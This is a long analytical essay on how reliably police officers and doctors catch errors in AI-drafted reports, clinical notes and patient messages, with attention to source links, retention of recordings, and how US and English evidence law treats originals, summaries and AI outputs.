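Reports that officers write without AI also contain errors. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compared witness interviews with the statements officers wrote from them, and found 13 statements with information the witness had never mentioned. The officers may have learned it elsewhere and misremembered the source. A fair test of Draft One would count the errors in both kinds of report and check whether AI errors are harder for officers to notice.

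### False drafts and officers' memories

A false draft can change what officers remember about an incident. This can weaken the advantage they seem to have over other reviewers in checking drafts, which is that they were there. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report of the incident that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened.

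The false report significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. This is a problem for attestations about recollection, because an officer could read a false sentence, come to remember the event that way, and then sign in good faith that the report matches her memory.

The researchers tested two safeguards by having some participants look for errors in the report and others watch the body-camera footage. The journal abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective", while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, says they gave "partial protection". Both descriptions could be accurate if the safeguards removed much but not all of the effect. Neither abstract says how much remained, so we can't tell from them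 which safeguard worked better or whether the remaining effect is large enough to matter in court.

Real officers might do better than these participants, who had only read about the incident, because living through an event probably leaves a stronger memory than reading a summary. But an officer may attend several similar incidents in one shift and write about them hours later. Participants also looked for errors or watched the footage because the researchers asked them to, so the experiment helps estimate *d* but doesn't show whether busy officers would do either.

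Some earlier evidence suggests that watching footage helps officers correct their own statements. *Law and (rec)order* describes a study in which 11 officers wrote statements after a use-of-force exercise, then revised them after watching footage from cameras in their eyewear. The revised statements were more accurate, although some errors remained. Eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the officers may have read their own words more critically than they would read a fluent draft by a machine.

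Writing a report also helps officers remember an incident. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a panel discussion, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argues that officers will remember less as they move from writing reports to reviewing them. He suggests that they start with their own notes or outline, have the model turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. This is close to the "own answer first" kind of friction, and it would give officers their own record to compare with the AI's draft. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief on the same panel, worries about an officer telling a court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

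### Time and quality

One argument for Draft One, Axon's report-writing program, is that it could save time for understaffed police departments. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes Michigan departments that struggle to fill basic jobs and hope to save time on paperwork. Axon claims on its website that the program halves the time needed to write a report. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes the number of Michigan departments using AI for reports as small but growing.

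A police sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press (2024) that Draft One's account of a search with his dog was better than he could have written and included a fact he hadn't remembered. This is a benefit of drafting from a recording, which holds more detail than anyone's memory. But the sergeant couldn't confirm the fact from memory, so he would have to play the recording to check it.

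#### The randomised trial

Axon first advertised the program with a much larger figure, an 82% reduction in writing time, which came from an officer at a department testing it. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

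Officers with Draft One were not significantly faster. The main analysis is hard to interpret because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. In a version that reduces their influence, officers with Draft One took about 2% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% less to 20% more. A modest saving is therefore possible, but halving the time is not plausible for that department and that version of the program. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

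Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative may be too small a part of the job for automated drafting to save much time. Officers also have to enter data on every person and piece of property, and many already use templates for common incidents. Reviewing the draft also takes time. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that the city's deputy police chief said reviewing cut into the time officers saved.

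The lack of a time saving could mean that officers checked the drafts. If they had only skimmed them before signing, they should have finished sooner, unless writing the narrative was never a big part of the work. The training in Manchester repeatedly stressed careful review, and some officers may have followed it. But the trial measured only how long reports took, so we can't tell whether officers spent that time checking the draft, rewriting its style or entering data.

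Adams says in the RTI discussion that about half of the officers who used the program still believed it had saved them time. A department that relies on surveys could easily conclude that the tool works. Manchester decided not to buy it. The quote for Draft One alone was around 11% of what the department had left each year after paying its staff.

#### Supervisors as a second check

A sergeant normally approves a report before it goes further and might catch what the officer missed. In a later study, Adams and other researchers asked 92 supervisors, who averaged nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors weren't told which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

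Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), but there was no reliable difference in overall quality. The American Civil Liberties Union quotes Adams's estimate that the accuracy effect would move a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared six ratings, and the result wouldn't survive a standard correction for that. It also concerns how accurate a report seemed to a supervisor, which may differ from how well it matched the recording.

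The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete. We'd expect the lower rating, since the program can't describe anything that wasn't said aloud. A supervisor who has only the text can sense that something is missing but can't tell what it is.

ACLU (2024) argues that officers won't always review drafts as carefully as they should, so some invented statements will end up in reports and cause injustice. Its later article adds that the problem of drafts contaminating officers' memories can't be solved even in theory. That seems too pessimistic, since Spearing and colleagues found that two simple safeguards reduced the damage. However, one of these was watching the footage, which Draft One doesn't require officers to do.

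### How often officers replay the recording

None of these studies measured how often officers play the recording before they sign, so the rate for Draft One is unknown. Mustafa and Husain point out that earlier evaluations of AI tools for body-camera audio looked at adoption and time saved, but not at whether the outputs were correct.

Officers probably don't often check AI-drafted reports against the full recording, because replaying it can take longer than writing the report without AI. One Oklahoma City sergeant's search lasted nearly an hour, and he would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing it up. If each sentence in the draft linked to its place in the audio, he could check a few important moments in far less time. Departments that buy the program to save time therefore have good reason to want such links.

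A department could already measure how often officers open the recording before signing an AI-drafted report. According to EFF, Axon's user logs show when an officer accesses a piece of evidence, so an analyst could check whether the officer did so between requesting a draft and signing it. Opening a recording isn't the same as listening to it, but a low rate would show that officers sign most drafts without checking them against the recording.

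A department that keeps its original drafts could also estimate how many errors officers correct. Reviewers would compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings, list the errors, and check which ones remained in the signed reports. If officers who had opened the footage removed a much larger share of errors than those who hadn't, that would suggest the footage helped, though careful officers may be more likely both to open it and to catch errors. If the two groups removed about the same share, officers would probably be relying on memory, and the department would have little reason to think that putting the footage beside the draft had improved its reports.

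## Clinical notes and messages drafted by AI

Doctors who review AI-drafted notes, like police officers who review AI-drafted reports, were present for the events described, so they can catch some errors from memory without opening the recording. Most studies of AI scribes measure this kind of review, and there is much less evidence on whether source links improve it.

### From consultation to draft

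AI scribes, also called ambient scribes, work much like Draft One. They transcribe the consultation, label the speakers and use a language model to arrange what seems clinically relevant into a note. The doctor then edits the note and approves it for the patient's record. *For the record*, a research review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that scribes took about a minute to draft a note from a 15-minute consultation.

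Some AI scribes also give the model the patient's existing record. If a statement in the note comes from an old letter in that record, a link to the transcript can't lead to its source.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 unreviewed notes. The figure falls to 24.8% not counting invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still recorded a physical examination and described the rash.

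AI models counted the errors, and the count depended heavily on their instructions. A model told to reject any alleged error that it could reasonably defend upheld 9.3% of a sample. With a more lenient instruction, the same model upheld 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two doctors checked 33 of the errors in the final count and agreed with 32. One of them also judged nine rejected errors to be genuine, so 31.3% is probably an underestimate by ordinary clinical standards.

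### Tracing a sentence back

Abridge, which makes an ambient scribe, offers a feature called Linked Evidence. When a doctor highlights any text in a note in the web editor, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript. She can then double-click that passage or press a play button to hear the original audio. This lets her catch transcription errors, such as one in O'Kane and colleagues' review that changed the time in an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

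She can also search the whole transcript for a keyword, which should help her catch an invented "no masses found". If she searches for "mass" and "lump" and finds nothing, she has good reason to delete the sentence.

A link can lead to a real passage and still mislead. In one consultation, a doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) lists this among scribes' predictable errors. A doctor who played only the linked passage would hear the treatment mentioned and might miss the correction that followed.

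Abridge's instructions include no figures on how often doctors use Linked Evidence, and there seem to be no published logs of such use for any scribe, so the rate of use in clinics is unknown. Vendors could probably measure it. Counting how often doctors play the audio would be better than counting highlights, because doctors also highlight text to edit it.

#### Summaries of a whole record

Links matter more when the doctor has never met the patient. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a design for summaries of long medical records. When a reader clicks on a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights that sentence.

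To find the match, the software represents each sentence as a list of numbers and picks the source sentence whose numbers are most similar. It classes the match as "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70, where 1 is the maximum. That label overstates what the score shows, since a statement and its denial can have very similar numbers. The interface shows only one source sentence, even if the summary combines several.

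Forty-six medical students, residents and doctors tried the design on invented patient records in sessions of about half an hour. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and many liked going straight to the relevant line instead of searching a long note. Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether the design helped participants find errors or how long each check took.

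Participants wanted to check only the statements that were important or unexpected. That saves time, but a reader who doesn't know the patient can't easily tell which statements are unexpected. An invented history of diabetes looks ordinary in the record of a 60-year-old she has never met, though the patient's regular doctor would probably notice it at once.

### Memory and the recording

A doctor's knowledge of her patient is sometimes a better standard for checking a drafted note than the recording of the visit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, give the example of a change from "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a form that resists treatment. If the doctor didn't use the longer term during the visit, the recording would support only the vaguer one.

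Doctors checking a draft from memory will probably notice an event that never happened, such as a physical examination during a telephone visit. They are probably worse at noticing wrong details, such as whether the patient said two weeks or three. Memory also fades, though there seem to be no measurements of how quickly doctors forget the details they need to check a note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors assessed drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. For a quarter of the drafts, the gap was more than 21 hours. Reading the draft may also alter the doctor's memory of the visit, as Spearing and colleagues found with false police reports.

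We can add memory to the chain. Let *m* be the share of errors that the doctor catches and corrects without opening the source, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that she catches through the source link. Then

share of errors caught = m + (1 − m) × s.

Suppose that *s* is 5%, as in the first row of the worked example, and that *m*, the share of errors she catches from memory, is 60% soon after the visit. She then catches 62% of errors in total, so the link adds only two percentage points. If she waits until the next day and *m* falls to 20%, the total drops to 24%. To get back to 62%, she would have to catch more than half of the remaining errors through the link. The numbers are invented, but they show why reviewing a draft soon after the visit could do more for accuracy than a link that doctors rarely open.

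### What doctors catch

#### Replies to patients

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts, four of them with serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- a typo in the name of a drug;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines;
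- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Yet 90% said they found the drafts trustworthy.

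Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without editing them. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to see whether doctors are checking would therefore count some drafts with missed errors as properly checked.

A source link might not have helped the doctors much. They already had the patient's message and could have noticed the signs of a blood clot in it. To catch the outdated vaccine guidance, they needed to know or look up the current rules.

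Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained a planted error. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors have less reason to stay alert.

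#### Notes from real visits

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 doctors who had volunteered used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes on real patients over two months in 2024. They assessed 356 of the drafts, reported four kinds of error, and rated from 0 to 5 the harm each could cause if nobody corrected it.

| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts with a harm rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
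| Contained something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Misused or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Showed possible bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan. If the same rate applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained an error this serious.

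The doctors who assessed the drafts had also conducted the visits, and nobody compared the drafts with the recordings. The table therefore includes only the errors that doctors noticed when the researchers asked them to look. We can't tell from it how many errors they overlooked, or how many they would have caught on an ordinary day.

In the vendor's data on edits to 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes, since doctors reported no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. But one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this difference, as ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors, but some doctors may also have checked much less carefully than others.

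#### What they change

Doctors correct facts as well as style in AI drafts. Guo and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, and identified 713 edits. Of these edits, 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% drugs and 26% diagnoses. Only 7% concerned language and style.

In one example, a doctor changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to 500 mg. A doctor could spot that mistake without checking the recording, because "one pump" is an odd dose for Keppra. A plausible wrong dose would be much harder to notice. Guo and colleagues looked only at notes that doctors had edited, so their study can't show how many such errors went uncorrected. Many of the edits added detail rather than correcting a mistake.

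The Romanian hospital survey, in which staff reported checking about 70% of AI outputs line by line, also provides limited evidence about scribes. Of these users, 89% used ChatGPT, mostly to write referral letters and discharge documents, so they probably had no recording to check against. Stoiacovici and colleagues also found that 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

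#### Evidence that review works

The most encouraging result is from O'Kane and colleagues, who report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are probably shares of notes, in which case review removed such errors from nearly nine in ten of the affected notes.

Doctors in the message simulation caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. Their task differs in many ways from checking speech recognition, but one likely reason is that a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's errors usually read well. Review may therefore be less effective for scribes than it was for speech recognition alone. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations of ambient scribes spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which is enough time to play a few clips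 but not to replay a 15-minute consultation.

### Missing information

In most audits of scribes, omissions are the most common error. They made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but 23.1% in their own audit. Much of this gap may come from differences in counting. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis.

Omissions tend to be less dangerous than false statements. In one large study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 16.7% of omissions could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of invented sentences. At UC Davis, 11% of omissions and 22% of fabrications were rated 4 or 5 for harm.

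O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to catch. The evidence is limited because few studies directly compare detection rates for omissions and false statements. In the message simulation, 15 of the 20 doctors missed that a draft left out the warning about diabetic ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed each of the other errors.

The UC Davis survey included a question about whether the draft left out anything the doctors would have included, and they found more omissions than any other kind of error. The question probably made them recall the visit instead of just reading the text. An AI scribe could show the same question before the doctor signs, though doctors might stop thinking about it after many notes.

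Software can also compare the note with the transcript. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a system that maps the medical concepts in the transcript, finds those missing from the draft and has the AI scribe add them. It might be better to let the doctor choose which ones to add, because notes written with scribes are often longer already, and longer notes are harder to check.

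Doctors leave things out of their own notes too. According to O'Kane and colleagues, AI omits less than clinicians in direct comparisons but adds more irrelevant detail and invented content. A clinic that adopts an AI scribe may therefore have fewer omissions and more false statements in its notes, though a doctor reading a note can at least see the false statements and question them.

### What regulators ask for

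Regulators rely heavily on the doctor's review. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells users to check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the record. It asks them to consider extra checks in some cases, such as when the scribe has translated the conversation, but largely leaves the method to them.

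*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes. It found that the guidance on scribes treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard. The Australian safety commission warns that scribes can invent diagnoses, and a Welsh health board warns that they can confuse "does" with "does not". Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for software that flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure until a person has verified it. But the documents give much less detail on how to check a note or how much time to allow.

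Atiku calls verification an "unstable, moving target" because the software, the doctor's workload and her alertness all change. He analysed a report by English testers, who found errors in the summaries from every product they tried and noted that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A doctor who has learned an AI scribe's typical mistakes may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update. Atiku recommends that regulators define a reasonable standard of checking and protect time for it.

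His evidence comes from documents he coded alone, so it shows what regulators ask for, not what doctors do. The speech recognition results suggest that regulators are right to expect review to remove many errors. But reviewers did far worse in the message simulation, so regulators shouldn't assume that review has removed most of the errors in a signed note. To assume that, they would need detection rates for the scribes that doctors now use, which don't seem to exist.

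Checking AI-drafted notes is even harder for doctors who weren't at the visit. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) argue that source links help only reviewers who have the time, knowledge and authority to act on them. Their example is discharging a newborn from intensive care, where the relevant knowledge is spread across records, bedside observations and the family. A nurse could open every link in an AI-written discharge summary and still not know whether the parents can manage a feeding tube at home. The argument is plausible, but it rests on 64 Reddit discussions, few of which were about AI documentation, and the researchers present it as a theory to test.

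### How long the recording lasts

A doctor can check a note against the recording only while the recording exists. NHS England advises that organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisations need them to monitor the tool. It suggests doctors tell patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate".

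Retention periods vary widely elsewhere. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. UC Davis Health tells patients in *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* that it deletes all Abridge recordings after 30 days, and UCSF Health deletes its recordings within 30 days. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year retention period for audio, transcripts and notes.

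Heidi, another scribe company, saves no audio. Heidi's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* explains that customers can keep transcripts for one to 90 days. Without a recording, a doctor who uses Heidi has only her memory and the patient's other records to correct a misheard drug name.

Most American institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They do so mainly because they fear that patients' lawyers could use the transcripts in malpractice suits. Institutions rarely publish their policies, so the claim rests partly on conversations among colleagues. The 14- and 30-day limits at the Californian hospitals are consistent with the claim, since they leave enough time to edit a note but usually not enough for a patient to sue.

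Deleting the recording of a consultation protects the patient's privacy, because it may contain some of the most private things a person ever says. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the audio is kept under restricted access until the doctor has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period so that the hospital can check a sample. Thirty days would be ample for this check. The hospital could use the sample to calculate the detection rate that is missing from the research, as a police department could with its saved drafts.

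A short retention period helps patients much less, because they may not discover an error until another doctor acts on it. British patients can ask for a copy of the recording, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when they do, but the recording may already be gone. UCSF Health generally doesn't allow patients to make their own recordings. If a patient there finds a false diagnosis in her notes two months after a visit, the hospital will have deleted its recording, and she will probably have only her own account to dispute the signed note.

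## What evidence law requires of originals, copies and machine outputs

If that patient sued, the court would need a substitute for the deleted recording. Judges have dealt with lost and doubtful originals for centuries, and the rules they developed mostly concern *r* in the chain, because they cover whether a source survives and whether it is genuine. They also involve a checker missing from the designs so far, an opponent who gains by finding a mistake.

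### The best-evidence rule

Under the best-evidence rule, a party who wants to prove the contents of a writing or recording has to produce the original. The rule grew out of a broader principle that parties must bring the best evidence the nature of the case allows, which Lord Hardwicke stated in the English case *Omychund v Barker* (1744). Later judges gave up most of that principle but kept it for documents.

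Courts required originals for practical reasons. Clerks copied documents by hand and could drop a line or misread a figure. A party who held the only original could offer a false copy. Even an honest copy of one clause might omit the next clause, which changed its meaning, and a handwritten copy wouldn't show an erasure or a change of ink. An AI summary of a recording has similar weaknesses, since it can include misheard words or invented content and leave out important context.

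The best evidence rule applies only when a party is trying to prove the content of a document or recording. Someone who heard a conversation can testify about it from memory even if a recording exists. In *Meyers v. United States* (1948), a federal appeals court let a lawyer describe what a witness had told a Senate subcommittee, although there was a transcript. A police officer can likewise describe an arrest that her body camera recorded. But a program that summarises the audio afterwards relies only on the recording, so its summary is evidence of what the recording contains, and the rule applies.

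### The American rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have similar rules. Under Rule 1002, proving the content of a writing, recording or photograph requires the original. For computer data, any readable output that accurately reflects the data counts as an original, so a party can submit a printout instead of the storage device.

Rule 1003 allows a duplicate, such as a photocopy or a copied audio file, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. A duplicate has to come from a process that accurately reproduces the original. An AI transcript probably doesn't qualify, because it leaves out tone, pauses and overlapping voices even when every word is right.

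Rule 1004 lets a party use other evidence of the content in four situations:

- the originals are lost or destroyed, and the party offering the other evidence didn't cause this in bad faith;
- no available court process can obtain them;
- the opponent has the original and fails to produce it after being put on notice;
- the content has little to do with the main issue in the case.

In *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986), a graphic artist claimed that the giant walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back* copied creatures he had drawn years earlier. He had no original drawings, so he offered reconstructions. The trial judge excluded them because he found that Seiler had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith, and the appeals court agreed. Without the originals, nobody could tell whether Seiler had reproduced his own drawings or the film's machines.

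A hospital that deletes recordings on a routine schedule usually isn't acting in bad faith, so Rule 1004 would probably let it use other evidence of what a recording contained. The patient could also testify from memory about the conversation. These rules therefore don't require a hospital to keep anything. Other law can, but in federal civil cases the general duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. By then, a hospital that keeps recordings for 30 days may already have deleted the one at issue.

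Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of material too bulky to examine conveniently in court. The party must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge can order the party to bring them to court. The underlying material has to be admissible, but the party need not put all of it into evidence.

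Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a slide that helps jurors follow a witness's testimony. An aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't take it into the jury room. A judge may allow one unless the risk of misleading the jury or causing similar harm substantially outweighs its usefulness. The same summary can fall under Rule 1006 if a party offers it as proof, or under Rule 107 if the party uses it to explain other proof.

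### Why England largely gave the rule up

English courts now generally admit copies and consider a missing original when deciding how much weight to give the copy. Lord Denning wrote in *Garton v Hunter* (1969) that the old best evidence rule had gone. In *Kajala v Noble* (1982), the court held that what remained of it didn't apply to films and tapes. Parliament has since let parties in both civil and criminal cases prove a statement in a document with an authenticated copy, even a copy of a copy.

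The old reasons for requiring originals had become weaker, because photocopiers don't skip lines and parties to a civil case normally see each other's documents before trial. In *Springsteen v Masquerade Music* (2001), a dispute over the copyright in Bruce Springsteen's early recordings, the Court of Appeal let him rely on other evidence of documents that were missing. But a judge may give a substitute no weight if the party could easily produce the original and doesn't.

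This change makes sense for photocopies, which rarely introduce errors. Treating AI summaries the same way would be riskier. A summary involves many choices about what to include and how to word it, so it is more like a clerk's account of a document than a photocopy.

### An AI summary and transcript of 200 hours of calls

Suppose a company sues a sales contractor for lying to its customers. It has recordings of 200 hours of his calls and offers an AI transcript and an AI summary of them as evidence. At 150 words a minute, the calls contain about 1.8 million words, so a transcript with a 5% word error rate would contain about 90,000 errors. Listening to all the calls once would take a person five 40-hour weeks.

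| What the company wants to do | Main rule | What it has to provide | What the jury should rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the summary as proof of what was said | 1006 | The recordings or copies of them, in time for the contractor to examine them | The summary |
| Show the summary as a slide to explain other evidence | 107 | The slide, for the court's record where practicable | The other evidence |
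| Show the transcript while playing the calls | Case law on aids to listening | The audio and the transcript | The audio |
| Offer the transcript alone, though the audio exists | 1002 | The audio, or the transcript will usually be inadmissible | The audio |
| Offer the transcript after losing the audio | 1004 | An explanation of the loss | The transcript, if the judge admits it |

#### The summary

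The company can't satisfy Rule 1006 by handing over the transcript, because the recordings are the originals. It also has to show that the calls are admissible. The contractor's own words shouldn't be a problem, since the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's statements when an opponent offers them against him. Customers' statements may need a separate justification.

Courts also expect a Rule 1006 summary to be accurate and free of argument, and they usually want a witness who can explain how it was prepared. An employee who typed "summarise these calls" can describe the prompt but can't explain why the model left out a particular call. Someone who had compared each statement in the summary with the audio would be a more useful witness. Rule 1006 doesn't require the company to link statements to times in the recordings, though links would make the contractor's right to examine the recordings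 much more valuable.

The summary's wording can also affect whether a judge admits it. "He mentioned a refund in 41 calls" describes the content of the calls, and someone can check it by counting. A judge might exclude a conclusion such as "He manipulated elderly customers" as argument, or apply the rules on opinion evidence to it. Language models often mix facts and conclusions in one sentence, so the company would have to edit the summary carefully before offering it as evidence.

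#### When the transcript and the recording differ

When jurors are given a transcript of a recording, American judges commonly tell them that the recording is the evidence and that they should go by what they hear if the transcript differs. The parties may agree on a transcript before trial. If they can't agree, the judge may check the disputed passages or give jurors both versions.

The instruction ranks the sources correctly, but it may not fully protect the contractor. Suppose he says "we can't guarantee that" on a poor line, and the transcript has "we can guarantee that". Jurors who read the wrong word while listening may think they hear it, so it would be safer to play the clip before showing the text.

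When a recording is in another language, judges usually tell jurors to accept the English translation in evidence, even if some of them speak the language, so that everyone decides on the same evidence. A party therefore has to challenge a bad translation before the jury deliberates. If an AI system made the translation, most jurors won't be able to notice its errors by listening to the recording.

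### Authentication

Before a jury can consider the recordings, the company has to authenticate them. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that they are genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. Testimony from an employee who recognises the contractor's voice and knows how the phone system stores calls would normally be enough.

Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence sufficient to authenticate an item. One of them, 901(b)(9), requires evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, parties have also been able to use written certificates instead of bringing a technician to court. A qualified person can certify a record generated by an electronic system under Rule 902(13), or data copied from a device or file under Rule 902(14). In both cases the other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect and challenge the material.

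A certificate for copied data often relies on a hash value, a number that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change the number, so matching values show that the copy is exact, but not that the original was genuine. For the 200 hours of calls, a hash can prove that the contractor received the same audio files the company holds. Another certificate can show which program made the transcript, but neither the hash nor the certificate proves that the transcript has the right words.

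The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, also explains that certification under Rule 902(13) covers an AI output's authenticity but doesn't assure its reliability, because an output can be authentic even if the program that produced it is bad.

#### How courts use Rule 901(b)(9)

The phrase "accurate result" blurs this distinction. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines how courts apply it. A search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 found only 19 that discussed authentication under the rule. In 12 of them, courts held the evidence admissible or potentially admissible.

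The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. More often, the court mentioned the rule as a possible method, or the opponent argued that the offering party should have used it. Thirteen of the opinions also discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge, which can usually authenticate the evidence instead.

For most evidence, a party can authenticate an item without proving that its contents are correct, but several courts treated accuracy as part of authenticity for machine outputs. One relied on an earlier appeals decision under which a party offering Google Earth images would have to show that the service was reliable and accurate. Another rejected certificates for a UPS truck's tracking data because they didn't address the system's accuracy. A third considered whether a witness who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail had shown that the device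 was accurate.

The essay concludes that abolishing 901(b)(9) might cause little disruption. That may be right, but 19 opinions are weak evidence of how often lawyers use the rule, because there is usually no ruling when nobody objects to a phone record or GPS log. The study is more useful for showing that judges can confuse evidence that an output came from a system with evidence that the output is correct. A court could make the same mistake by treating an AI vendor's certificate as proof that a summary was correct.

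### Proposed Rule 707

American law already has a stricter test for expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must show that her testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that she has reliably applied. Any AI tool she uses comes under the same scrutiny. But a party might instead call an employee who only ran the program. The committee gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works.

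Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to some AI outputs that parties offer without an expert. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The draft was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

Many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" covered too much. At its May 2026 meeting, the committee revised the draft but didn't recommend adopting it. The committee's report went in June to the Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules. The revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional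 circumstances.

The accompanying note suggests that a judge consider, among other things, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system, whether the opposing party has access to it, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. These are sensible questions for any system that summarises recordings. A hosted model's output may be hard to reproduce after only a year, because the company that runs the model may have replaced it.

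#### What the rule would cover

Rule 707 would apply only where the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Transcribing a clear English phone call takes no special expertise, so an ordinary AI transcript of the contractor's calls would probably fall outside the rule. A translation, or an analysis concluding that two voices belong to the same person, would be more likely to fall within it.

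Summaries are harder to classify. Anyone with patience can list the calls that mention refunds, but it may take expertise to decide that certain phrases are code for a bribe. Even if Rule 707 came into force, the opponent's access to the recordings would probably still be the main protection against errors in a simple AI summary.

#### Arguments over the rule

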